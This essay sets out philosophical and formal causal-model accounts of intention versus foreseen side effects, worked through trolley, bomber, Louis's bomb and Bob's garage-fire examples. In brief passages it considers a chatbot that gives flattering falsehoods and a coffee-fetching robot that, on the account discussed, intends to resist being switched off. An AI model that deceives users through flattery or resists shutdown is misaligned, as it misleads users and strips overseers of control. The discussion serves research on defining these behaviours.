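# Foreseen side effects and intended outcomes in formal accounts of agent intention

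## What it means to foresee an effect without intending it

In the philosophy of action and in criminal law, a foreseen side effect is an outcome that an agent expects its action to cause but does not act in order to cause. An intended outcome is at least part of the agent's reason for acting. It may be the agent's end or a means to that end. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than two centuries about how much this difference matters. Computer scientists have since joined them because they want definitions of intention exact enough to apply to software.

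The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes several uses of the word "intention". Someone can intend to finish a job by the end of the month, can type a word intentionally, and can type it with the intention of writing a sentence. Most of the formal work concerns the last, the intention with which an agent acts.

### Wanting, aiming, expecting and risking

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff gives the example of a person who crosses a snow-covered lawn, knowing that this will leave footprints. To extend the example, suppose she is hurrying to a bus stop on the far side. She aims to get across, expects to leave footprints, and risks slipping on ice under the snow, which she thinks is possible but unlikely.

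Wanting an effect is also different from intending it. Someone may dislike a lawn's owner and enjoy the thought of spoiling the lawn, yet cross it only to catch a bus. People also intend things they would rather avoid. Duff describes a man who dislikes Manchester but boards a plane because it goes there, Manchester being his best escape route from London. He intends to go to Manchester. If he had boarded the plane only because it was the first one out, he would have known just as well where he was going, but he would not have intended to go there.

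Duff distinguishes intended effects from merely foreseen ones by asking what would count as failure. If the plane lands at Luton instead, the man who only wanted to leave London has still succeeded. If the snow has frozen too hard to hold a footprint, the woman still catches her bus.

Much of the disagreement comes from a possible difference between doing something intentionally and intending to do it. Suppose the owner has asked everyone to keep off the snow. The footprints are then a reason against crossing, and the owner can fairly ask the woman why she marked the lawn. Duff holds that she marks it intentionally, although she does not intend to mark it. If nobody cares about the snow, she has nothing to answer for, so even "intentionally" is the wrong word. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, draws a similar distinction on different grounds, arguing that to do something intentionally,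 a person must intend something, but not necessarily that very thing. Ordinary speakers also seem to make this distinction. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, cites experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people readily said that an agent brought about a foreseen effect intentionally, but most avoided saying that the agent intended it.

### Bentham, Sidgwick and Anscombe

Jeremy Bentham gave the distinction its legal vocabulary in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called a consequence directly intentional if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led the person to act. He called it obliquely intentional if the person foresaw it as likely but that prospect was not one of those causes.

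Bentham illustrates the distinction between direct and oblique intention with the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag, saw that he was as likely to kill the king as the stag, and shot anyway, the king's death was obliquely intentional. If he shot the king out of hatred, the death was directly intentional and also his ultimate end. If he shot the king in order to rob the body, the death was directly intentional but only as a means. If the danger to the king did not occur to him, the death was unintentional. Bentham counted oblique consequences as intentional, as well as direct ones, and his oblique category included consequences that merely looked likely. Lawyers today usually reserve "oblique intent" for results that the actor knew to be virtually certain.

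Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, went further and dropped the division, proposing in *Methods of Ethics* that "intention" should cover all the consequences an agent foresees as certain or probable. He argued that we cannot escape blame for bad results we foresaw by pleading that we didn't desire them, either for their own sake or as a means, because they are still "clearly chosen or willed by us". He used "motive" for what the agent desired. A man who commits perjury to save a parent therefore has a bad intention and a good motive.

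Elizabeth Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Sidgwick's definition "obviously incorrect" and attacked the view of responsibility that went with it. She imagined a man who has a duty to support a child and must either do something disgraceful or go to prison. If he goes to prison, the child loses his support. On Sidgwick's view, he is exactly as responsible for that loss as if he had cut the child off on purpose. He therefore has to weigh the loss against the disgraceful act, and may well conclude that the act is the lesser evil. Anscombe thought this corrupting, and added that Sidgwick's view lets people excuse the results of terrible actions by showing that they had not foreseen them.

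Her complaint is a little unfair as a point about the word "intention". Sidgwick conceded that people who speak of the intention of an act usually mean its desired consequences, and he offered the wider sense for exact moral and legal discussion. Her argument about responsibility is better, but it only counts against the claim that intended and foreseen harms carry the same weight. A person could accept her argument and still think that agents must answer for harms they foresaw, which is roughly Duff's position.

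Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where an answer gives a reason for acting. She tested this on a man who pumps water into a house, knows that the water will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. The poisoning is not part of his answer to "Why are you pumping?" Anscombe went on to ask whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. The worry is fair, since the excuse is easy to make, and it is a good reason to look for a test based on what the agent would do rather than what the agent reports.

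### Two bombers

The standard modern pair of cases comes from Michael Bratman's *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces the passage. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children, terrorize the population and so weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children in it. He has worried about this a great deal, but has decided that the military gain outweighs the harm. Both men expect the same deaths, which are a means for Terror Bomber but a side effect for Strategic Bomber.

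Bratman was interested in the bombers' psychology, not in whether either bombing is permissible. Peet lists three features of intention, drawn from Bratman, that are missing in side-effect cases, and they fit the bombers well. An agent who intends an outcome has to work out how to bring it about, rules out options that conflict with it, and usually makes an effort to achieve it. Suppose the children move to another town the night before the raid. Terror Bomber now has to find out where they went and change his route, while Strategic Bomber can bomb the plant as planned, relieved that the children are gone.

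Peet takes seriously the opposing argument that Strategic Bomber does intend the children's deaths. An honest deliberator chooses a whole package, which here includes both the destruction of the plant and the deaths. If deciding on something means forming an intention to do it, Strategic Bomber intends the whole package. Bratman accepted that people decide between whole packages but denied that they must intend every part of the one they choose. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whom Duff discusses, took a middle position. He held that a hunter who shoots a stag knowing that he will also kill the king intends the two deaths together, but does not act with the intention of killing the king.

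Many Catholic moral philosophers rely heavily on the distinction between intending a harm and foreseeing it. Under the principle of double effect, knowingly causing a harm in pursuit of a proportionate good can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. Anscombe drew a related distinction about killing in war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she held that choosing to kill the innocent as a means is always murder, but that whether it is murder to choose something else, knowing it is statistically certain to kill them, depends on the details.

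### Causal models and the counterfactual test

A definition of foresight and intention that a computer could apply must represent what an agent believes its actions will do and how much it cares about those effects. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables linked by equations that describe how each depends on others.

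Their simplest example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. The model needs three variables. *A* is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not, *F* is 1 if the five die and 0 if not, and *M* is 1 if the one man dies and 0 if not. The equations are *F* = 1 − *A* and *M* = *A*.

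To set *M* to 1 by hand, one replaces the equation *M* = *A* with *M* = 1 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This differs from learning that *M* is 1, since anyone who learned that the man had died would infer that the agent had pulled the lever. Setting *M* by hand implies nothing about the lever, so one can work out what would happen if the man died and the trolley stayed on the main track.

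A utility represents the agent's preferences by assigning a number to each complete outcome. Suppose each death counts as −1. Pulling the lever then scores −1 and leaving it scores −5, so the agent pulls. When chance is involved, an action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the man has a one-in-five chance of jumping clear, pulling has an expected utility of −0.8. Whether he jumps is a chance factor outside the agent's control, and a setting specifies the values of all such factors. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents choose the action with the highest expected utility.

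The counterfactual test can now be put in words. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some alternative action at least as good for the agent. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate it with Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Here is the test applied to the lever, in the version where the man cannot jump clear:

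| What the agent does | What is guaranteed | Deaths | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulls the lever | Nothing | 1 | −1 |
| Leaves it | Nothing | 5 | −5 |
| Leaves it | The five survive | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it | The man dies | 6 | −6 |

If the five were guaranteed to survive, leaving the lever alone would become the better choice, so the agent intends to save them. If the man were guaranteed to die, leaving the lever alone would be even worse than before, so the agent does not intend his death. The same reasoning applies to the earlier cases. The woman would still cross the lawn if the footprints were guaranteed. If the children's deaths were guaranteed, Terror Bomber would have no reason to fly, but Strategic Bomber would still take off.

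This verdict is the same whether the man's death is certain or, because he might jump clear, only 80 percent likely. In both cases, the agent would still pull the lever if the death were guaranteed. Criminal law, by contrast, gives certainty a good deal of weight.

The choice of alternative can matter a lot. The lever case has only one alternative, but most decisions have several, and someone has to pick the reference action to compare with the agent's choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man choosing between two jobs that both pay $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents. He values the money at 5, impressing her at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working itself at -1. He takes the job that impresses her, for a total of 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because staying at home would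 be at least as good only if he were guaranteed both (worth 8). Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way.

Peet argues, independently of the causal-model literature, that whether someone intends an effect depends on the alternative it is compared with. In Peet's version of the pumping case, a billionaire pays Ben $3,000,000 to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben discovers a family inside and reluctantly keeps pumping. It sounds wrong to say that Ben intends to kill the family. It sounds natural to say that he intends to kill them rather than stop pumping, but false to say that he intends to kill them rather than let them live. If Peet is right, the definition's dependence on alternatives is not a flaw, because the question of whether Ben intended the deaths is incomplete without a specified alternative.

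### What depends on the classification

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure an agent's degree of blameworthiness, from 0 to 1, by how much the action raised the chance of the outcome, with a reduction if avoiding it would have been burdensome. The formula does not include intention, so the agent who pulls the lever is fully blameworthy for the man's death while intending only to save the five. Their degree of praiseworthiness, by contrast, is zero unless the agent intended the outcome. They treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate components of moral responsibility.

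The distinction matters more for punishment, because some crimes require intent. Duff describes the Victorian case of Barrett, who set off a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian friends and killed twelve people living nearby. His plan would not have failed if everyone had survived, so by the counterfactual test he did not intend to kill. The court still convicted him of murder, reasoning that he must have known the bomb was likely to cause death. English judges have since narrowed the rule to results that the defendant foresaw as virtually certain.

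Some wrongs are also defined partly by intent. Ward and colleagues point out that the traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive, and they list deception and manipulation among the concepts that rest on intention. Researchers who study AI systems have often avoided relying on intent. One group whom Ward and colleagues cite defined lying for language models without mentioning it, because it was unclear what intent would mean there. Suppose a chatbot gives a false but flattering answer because users reward flattery whether or not they believe it. The chatbot expects the user to end up with a false belief but gains nothing from that belief. On the counterfactual test it does not intend to deceive, so it has not lied by the traditional definition, but it has lied if that definition uses Sidgwick's wider sense of "intention".

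## A bomb at a lunch table: the counterfactual test

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner develop their definition of intention using the example of a murder. Rufus stands between his cousin Louis and an inheritance, so Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. The bomb will kill them both. Louis values Rufus's death at 100 and going to jail at −200, and does not care what happens to Sibella. Suppose he thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of going to jail, an expected loss of 20. Bombing is then worth 80 to him and leaving the bomb at home is worth 0, so he plants it.

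The simplest counterfactual test covers one death at a time. Louis would have no reason to risk jail by planting the bomb if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were the one about to die. By this test, he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, which seems right.

But suppose Louis wants them both dead and values each death at 50. Bombing is still worth 80. If either were about to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, since that death is worth 50 to him and the risk of jail subtracts only 20. The simple test therefore implies that he intends neither death, which is absurd. Any repair has to get this case right without also counting Sibella's death as intended in the first case, where Louis was indifferent to it.

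### Intending to affect a variable

The repair first defines what it means to intend to affect a variable, such as whether Rufus dies (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Definition 4.4). It then defines which value of that variable the agent intends (Definition 4.8).

Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of the action *a* that the agent chose, using the agent's own probabilities and preferences. Let *O′* be a set of variables, and let EU(*a′*, *O′*) be the expected utility of an alternative *a′* when the variables in *O′* take the values that *a* would have given them and everything else follows from *a′*. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to some set *O′* that meets two conditions:

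- EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, *O′*) for at least one alternative *a′* in the reference set, which is the set of alternatives under comparison.
- No smaller set drawn from *O′* meets the first condition. This is the minimality condition.

If Louis is indifferent to Sibella, his only alternative is to leave the bomb at home. With Rufus's death guaranteed, staying at home is worth 100, which is more than the 80 he gets from bringing the bomb. With only Sibella's death guaranteed, staying at home is worth 0. So the set containing just Rufus's death meets both conditions. The set containing both deaths meets the first condition, because staying at home is again worth 100, but it fails the second, minimality, because Rufus's death is enough by itself. Without the minimality condition, Louis would count as intending both Sibella's death and the destruction of the tablecloth, simply because each can be listed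 alongside Rufus's death.

For the Louis who values each death at 50, staying at home is worth 50 if one death is guaranteed, which is less than 80, and 100 if both are. The pair is the smallest set of deaths that would keep him at home if guaranteed, so he intends to affect both.

An agent can have more than one minimal set. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get the tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her give. Giving also puts her on the mailing list for a newsletter. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 7. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 4, but if any two were guaranteed, it would be worth 8. Each pair of benefits is therefore a minimal set, so every benefit belongs to at least one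 minimal set, while the newsletter belongs to none.

"Guaranteed" here means that Rufus dies in exactly those settings where the bomb would have killed him, so if the bomb has only an even chance of going off, his death is not certain. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which adapts the definition to situations with several agents, makes this explicit with a nested counterfactual, in which the agent does one thing while the chosen variables behave as if the agent had done another. With an even chance, bombing is worth 50 − 20 = 30, and staying at home with Rufus's death guaranteed in this sense is worth 50, so Louis still intends to affect whether Rufus dies. Making the death certain would have made the comparison unfair, because it would have given Louis more than the bomb could.

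Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, points out that the agent's utility function has to cover all of these imagined combinations, including very strange ones such as an insurance payout for an explosion that never happened. We can easily say how Louis would feel if Rufus died without a bomb, but it is less clear what value anyone should put on a payout without an explosion, or whether an agent's preferences extend to such a case at all.

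An earlier version of the definition removes outcomes instead of guaranteeing them. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) represent a decision as an influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for choices, states of the world and sources of utility. They delete nodes and check whether the agent's best plan changes. A foreseen outcome is a side effect if removing it doesn't change the plan. In the 2018 test, Louis imagines that Sibella will die whatever he does. In the 2015 test, he imagines that she won't die even if he plants the bomb, as if she were wearing a bomb-proof vest. He plants it either way. The two tests agree in simple cases like his, where the values just add up.

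Ashton's restatement of the minimality condition compares *O′* only with smaller sets that still contain the outcome in question. On this wording, the Louis who is indifferent to Sibella intends to kill her. The set containing both deaths meets the first condition, and the only smaller set that still contains her death is her death alone, which doesn't meet it, so the pair counts as minimal. This is presumably a slip, since the same rule would make almost any side effect intended. The original wording avoids this result because it also compares the pair with the set containing only Rufus's death, which does meet the first condition.

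Ashton also discusses a counterpart of the case with two equally valued deaths, in which a man blows up his own plane while holding two insurance policies on it. One suggestion is to merge outcomes that have the same causes if the agent likes them all or dislikes them all. Merging would certainly make both payouts intended, but it is less discriminating than the minimality condition. It would also make Sibella's death intended if Louis were only faintly pleased by it, since it has the same cause as Rufus's and he likes both.

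The test can go wrong, though, if the reference set is too large. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist called Daniel who values each school and each clinic at 1. Program 1 supports five schools and four clinics, program 2 supports two schools and five clinics, and each costs 1 to run. Daniel picks program 1, which is worth 8 in total. The reference set contains program 2 and doing nothing. If the number of schools were fixed at five, program 2 would be worth 9, so fixing the schools alone is enough to make him switch. If the number of clinics were fixed at four, program 2 would be worth only 5 and doing nothing 4, so he would stay with program 1. The test therefore implies that Daniel intends to support the schools but not the clinics, although he values them equally and paid for both.

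If the only alternative is doing nothing, the problem disappears. Guaranteeing the schools makes doing nothing worth 5, guaranteeing the clinics makes it worth 4, and guaranteeing both makes it worth 9, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set should usually consist of the default action, sometimes together with whatever society would regard as the right thing to do. This advice is sensible, but it leaves much to the modeler's discretion.

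### Intending a particular outcome

So far the definition only picks out variables. An agent can care about a variable and still hate the value it takes. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a doctor believes the only way to save a patient with lung cancer is to remove part of the lung. The operation is dangerous, and the patient dies from it. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death.

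Definition 4.8 deals with this. An agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if three things hold:

- The agent intends to affect the variable, in the sense of Definition 4.4.
- The agent gives some probability above zero to the action's leading to that value.
- Of all the values the agent thinks the action could lead to, none has a higher expected utility.

The doctor thinks the operation could cure or kill the patient, and a cure is better, so the doctor intends the cure. If Louis's bomb might fail to go off, he intends Rufus's death and not Rufus's survival. If the bomb is certain to work, only one outcome is possible, so the third condition has no effect. The definition does not require the intended outcome to happen. Ashton notes that this suits a legal system that punishes failed attempts.

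The outcome also doesn't have to be likely. Suppose the bomb has only a one-in-four chance of killing Rufus and the risk of jail is unchanged. Bombing is worth 25 − 20 = 5, so Louis still plants the bomb, and under the definition he intends Rufus's death just as much as before. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win $5,000,000, or that a doctor intends to cure a patient who has a 30 percent chance of complete remission. They think "hopes" is the better word in such cases. They seem right about English usage, but that would be a bad reason to change the definition, at least for legal purposes, because a would-be murderer with an unreliable bomb should not escape liability by saying that he only hoped it would work. Ashton notes that direct intent in law does not treat unlikely outcomes as less intentional than nearly certain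 ones.

The requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible is harder to defend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that someone who buys a lottery ticket might be happy with any prize over $10,000, and Ashton thinks the requirement is extreme when a merely good outcome would have been enough. Ward and colleagues raise two more serious objections. Under this requirement, an agent can intend an outcome it cannot influence, and can fail to intend the outcome that led it to act.

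A small change to Louis's case produces both errors. Suppose there is a slight chance that Rufus will die of natural causes before lunch, and that Louis would inherit a little more if Rufus did. The variable now has three values: Rufus survives, the bomb kills him, or he dies naturally. All three are possible if Louis plants a bomb that might not go off, and Louis benefits most from the natural death. So by Definition 4.8, Louis intends Rufus to die naturally, even though he can do nothing to bring that about. He does not intend to kill Rufus with the bomb, even though he planted it for that purpose.

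### When the side effect is welcome

Louis might welcome Sibella's death without intending it. Bioethics in Brief's *Principle of Double Effect* also draws this distinction, but Definition 4.4 preserves it only when the welcome effect is worth less than the action's penalty. The table adds two versions of Louis to the two already described. Both new versions value Rufus's death at 100, but one values Sibella's at 5 and the other at 30. The expected penalty from jail is 20 in every version.

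| Value of Rufus's death | Value of Sibella's death | Bombing | Staying home, Rufus's death guaranteed | Staying home, Sibella's death guaranteed | Staying home, both guaranteed | Deaths intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Rufus's |
| 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 100 | Both |
| 100 | 5 | 85 | 100 | 5 | 105 | Rufus's |
| 100 | 30 | 110 | 100 | 30 | 130 | Both |

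When Sibella's death is worth 5, Louis would stay at home if Rufus's death were guaranteed, so he does not intend hers. When it is worth 30, he would bomb the table even with that guarantee, because bombing is worth 110 and staying at home only 100. He would stay at home only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both. He intends Sibella's death when it is worth more than 20, the expected loss from jail, because he would then bomb the table for her death alone.

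This is somewhat reasonable, since a man who would have risked jail just to kill Sibella can hardly claim that her death played no part in his decision. But the verdict also depends on how much he expects to lose by bombing, even if his feelings about her stay the same. Suppose the police become careless and the chance of jail drops to one in fifty, for an expected loss of 4. For the Louis who values Sibella's death at 5, bombing is now worth 101 and staying at home with Rufus's death guaranteed is worth 100, so under the test he now intends to kill her. If he lost nothing by acting, every effect he welcomed would be intended, however little he valued it.

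*Intention and Genocide* (Kamm, 2025) uses a broader counterfactual test, on which an agent intends a foreseen outcome if its absence would give the agent at least some reason not to act, or to switch to another act that would produce it, even though the agent might still go ahead for other reasons. If Sibella cancelled lunch, the Louis who values her death at 5 would still bomb Rufus. But if he could kill them both at another table for the same risk, he would have a reason to move the bomb, so by Kamm's test he seems to intend her death even though he values it only slightly.

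The two tests agree if Louis actually has such a choice. Suppose he also owns a smaller bomb, which would kill only Rufus and carries the same risk of jail. The small bomb is worth 80 and the large one 85, so he uses the large one. If Sibella were certain to die anyway, the small bomb would also be worth 85. So when the reference set includes the small bomb, Definition 4.4 correctly counts Sibella's death as intended, because her death is the only advantage the large bomb has over the small one.

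Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a gentler example of the same effect. Someone can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of nice new shoes, or save George and keep the shoes dry. Each life is worth 10 to this person, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the effort of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George therefore comes to 9 and saving Tom and Jim to 8.5, so the person saves George. The rescuer intends only to save George when the alternative is doing nothing, but also intends to save the shoes when the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, because that rescue would be worth 19 if the shoes were guaranteed to stay dry.

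Choices between similar actions are therefore good evidence of intention. Kamm argues that if a state at war chooses one plan over another that is just as effective militarily, and the chosen plan destroys part of an ethnic group while the other does not, the choice can show that the state intended the destruction. When only one bomb is available, there is no such evidence, and Louis does not count as intending Sibella's death under Definition 4.4 at any value up to 20.

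Kamm also thinks that counterfactual tests sometimes give false positives for intention. Suppose a military planner bombs a facility only because the raid will also kill civilians, leaving the community too grief-stricken to rebuild it quickly. The planner would call off the raid if the civilians were going to survive. Kamm argues that the planner acts because the deaths will happen, not in order to bring them about. Under Definition 4.4, however, the planner does intend the deaths. Guaranteeing the destruction alone would not make staying at home as good as bombing, since the community would rebuild, and neither would guaranteeing the deaths alone. Guaranteeing both would, so the deaths belong to a minimal set.

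Kamm distinguishes intended deaths from foreseen ones by imagining that the bomb destroys the facility but spares the civilians. If the planner would not do anything extra to kill them, however easy, safe and undetectable, the deaths were not intended. This test is hard to build into a model of agents who maximize expected utility. The Louis who values Sibella's death at 5 would kill her by any means whose disutility to him was less than 5. An agent who benefits from a death but would do nothing to bring it about must care about how the death happens, and the simple utilities in these examples leave that out.

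Duff's test of failure is a rival approach, and *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a definition that applies it from the agent's own point of view. The Louis who values Sibella's death at 30 would still be 80 ahead if she survived the blast, so he would probably not think the bombing had failed, and on this definition he does not intend her death. An advantage of this test is that it depends less directly on the risk of jail. But "failure" is vague. If Louis values each death at 50 and Sibella survives, he has half of what he wanted and is 30 ahead, and it is unclear whether he should call that a failure.

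### The student who wants a job

The minimality condition can also exclude something that the agent plainly wants. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss an example from the philosopher Sander Beckers, in which a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she will get good grades, which will get her a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each and studying itself at −1, for a total of 19. Either benefit alone would have been enough to make her study. Intuitively, she intends to get both.

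If good grades are guaranteed, the job follows, so not studying is worth 20 and the grades are enough by themselves. If only the job is guaranteed, not studying is worth 10, because she still gets bad grades. Guaranteeing both gives 20, but that set is not minimal, because the grades alone are enough. By the definition, she intends to get good grades but does not intend to get a job.

The trouble arises because one thing she wants is a means to another. The same problem could clear Louis of intending a death he wants. Suppose that he again values each death at 50, but that the bomb will reach only Rufus, and Sibella will die because Rufus was about to give her a kidney. Guaranteeing Rufus's death now brings about Sibella's as well, which makes staying at home worth 100. Guaranteeing Rufus's death is therefore enough to keep Louis at home, and under the test, Sibella's death is no longer intended.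 Yet Louis wants her dead as much as he did when the blast was going to kill her, and her death alone would still be worth the risk.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose adding a variable to the student's model for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades. The value of 10 she had attached to the grades now attaches to this feeling. Not studying is worth 20 if the feeling and the job are both guaranteed, and 10 if only one of them is. The two together are a minimal set, so she intends to get the job. She still intends to get good grades, because they would bring her both the feeling and the job. The same change works for Louis if the model has separate variables for Rufus's death and for the inheritance it brings him.

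The repair gives the right answer only if the modeler already suspects that the student wants the job and looks for a variable to represent that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables, and they rely on a similar separation of variables when a trolley's side track loops back to the main one. This dependence is easier to accept when the modeler has invented the student. Someone inferring a real student's intentions from the outside has to decide whether good grades and the satisfaction of getting them are one variable or two, and that decision determines whether getting a job counts as intended.

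## A garage fire: intention as the reason for a policy

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Ward and colleagues use this case to introduce their definition of intention. They keep the idea behind Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test but drop the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one possible. Under that requirement, Louis could count as intending a natural death that he could do nothing to bring about.

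Their definition applies to a policy, a rule for what the agent does in response to whatever it observes. "Burn the garage on the first dry night" and "never burn it" are both policies. A policy fixes the agent's later choices as well as its present one, so the definition covers both plans and single acts.

Suppose the insurance payout is worth 100 to Bob, and the effort and risk of arson reduce his utility by 20. He also likes Alice, so his utility falls by another 10 if her car burns. Burning the garage is then worth 100 − 20 − 10 = 70, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

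### Outcomes in particular settings

Definition 6 says when an agent intentionally causes an outcome in a particular setting. Write π for the policy the agent follows and π′ for an alternative in the reference set. One picks some variables and, for each of them, some settings in which to guarantee its outcome. In those settings, the variable takes the value that π would have given it, even if the agent follows π′. In all other settings, it behaves normally. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if some choice of guarantees covers that outcome in that setting and meets two conditions:

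- With the guarantees in place, the expected utility of π′ is at least as high as the expected utility of π without them.
- No variable and no setting is superfluous. This is the minimality condition, extended to settings.

If Bob is certain about everything, there is only one setting, and the calculation is short.

| What is guaranteed if Bob leaves the garage alone | Value of leaving it alone | At least 70? |
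| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| The payout | 100 | Yes |
| The loss of the car | −10 | No |
| Both | 90 | Yes, but the payout is enough |

Bob therefore intentionally causes the payout but not the loss of the car.

The settings start to matter when some outcomes would have happened anyway. Suppose five settings are equally likely, and in one of them lightning will burn down the garage and the car that night whatever Bob does. Leaving the garage alone is now worth 90 in that setting and 0 in the others, or 18 on average. Guaranteeing the payout in three of the other four settings raises the average to 78, which is enough, but guaranteeing it in two raises it only to 58. Any three of the four are enough, so Bob intentionally causes the payout in each of the four. In the lightning setting, the guarantee adds nothing, so he does not intentionally cause the payout there, even though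 he lit a match.

Ward and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world, which means, roughly, that the outcome would not have happened if the agent had decided differently. This deals with Louis's problem. He intentionally causes Rufus's death in the settings where the bomb kills Rufus, but not in those where Rufus dies naturally before lunch.

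Whether an outcome is intended also depends on the agent's own model. In another of their examples, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him loses control of the car out of nervousness and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the driver's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are two different people, so he did not intentionally kill his uncle, although he wanted him dead and caused his death.

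The definition is also meant to count means as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it. So on this account the robot intends to resist being switched off, even if it cares only about the coffee.

### A path through the diagram

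Ward and colleagues also draw each case as a diagram, with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. In their diagram of the fire, arrows run from Bob's decision to the payout and from the payout to his utility. A third arrow runs from his decision to the car, but none runs from the car to his utility, because in this diagram Bob doesn't care what happens to the car.

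They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to the utility, guaranteeing the outcome doesn't affect how well the agent does. In both cases, the minimality condition excludes the guarantee because it is superfluous.

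But a path is not sufficient for intention. If Bob loses 10 when the car burns, the diagram needs an additional arrow from the car to his utility. This completes a path through the car, yet he still doesn't intend to destroy it. The arrow shows that he cares what happens to the car, not whether he wants it saved or burned. In the other direction, Ward and colleagues prove only that, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities would make the outcome intended.

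So the diagram can show without any numbers that an agent did not intend an outcome, but it can't show that the agent did. It is enough to rule out intention for the Bob who is indifferent to the loss, but for the Bob who would regret it, we also need to do the calculation.

The same path meets the graphical criterion for intention, which is also the criterion for what Tom Everitt and other researchers call an instrumental control incentive. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if changing only how its decision affects that variable would make the agent do better or worse. If Bob could burn the garage without affecting the car, he would end up with 80 instead of 70. He therefore has an incentive to control what happens to the car, perhaps by rolling it down the drive first, but he does not intend its loss.

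*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects to an earlier step, deciding what the agent wants. It uses the example of a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese, and argues that even with a working concept of intention, we still have to say what counts as wanting the cheese. The objection has little force against Bob, because his wants are stipulated, but it has more for a language model, where someone must decide which arrows lead to its utility before applying the criterion.

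### If Bob is slightly pleased about the car

Suppose instead that Bob dislikes Alice a little, so the loss of her car is worth 5 to him. Burning the garage is now worth 100 − 20 + 5 = 85. If there is only one setting, the verdict does not change. If the payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100, which is more than 85. The payout is therefore enough to explain why Bob burns the garage, and the loss of the car is a welcome side effect.

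We can divide the same situation into five equally likely settings, which might differ only in a detail that matters to no one, such as which of five clerks opens Bob's insurance claim. Each setting in which the payout is guaranteed adds 20 to the value of leaving the garage alone, and each setting in which the car's loss is guaranteed adds 1.

| Settings with the payout guaranteed | Settings with the car's loss guaranteed | Value of leaving the garage alone |
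| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 4 | 4 | 84 |
| 4 | 5 | 85 |
| 3 | 5 | 65 |

The fourth row totals 85, the same as the value of arson. Removing any one setting from either column brings the total below 85. The wording of Definition 6 allows two readings of the minimality condition, and whether Bob now intends to destroy the car depends on which reading is used.

On one reading, one tests whether a variable is superfluous by dropping it and keeping the settings chosen for the others. Dropping the car leaves the payout guaranteed in four settings, which is worth only 80, so the car is needed and Bob intentionally causes its loss in all five settings. Ward and colleagues drop a variable this way in their proof about paths. On the other reading, one can choose new settings for the remaining variables. Guaranteeing the payout alone in all five settings is worth 100, so the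 car is superfluous and Bob does not intend its loss.

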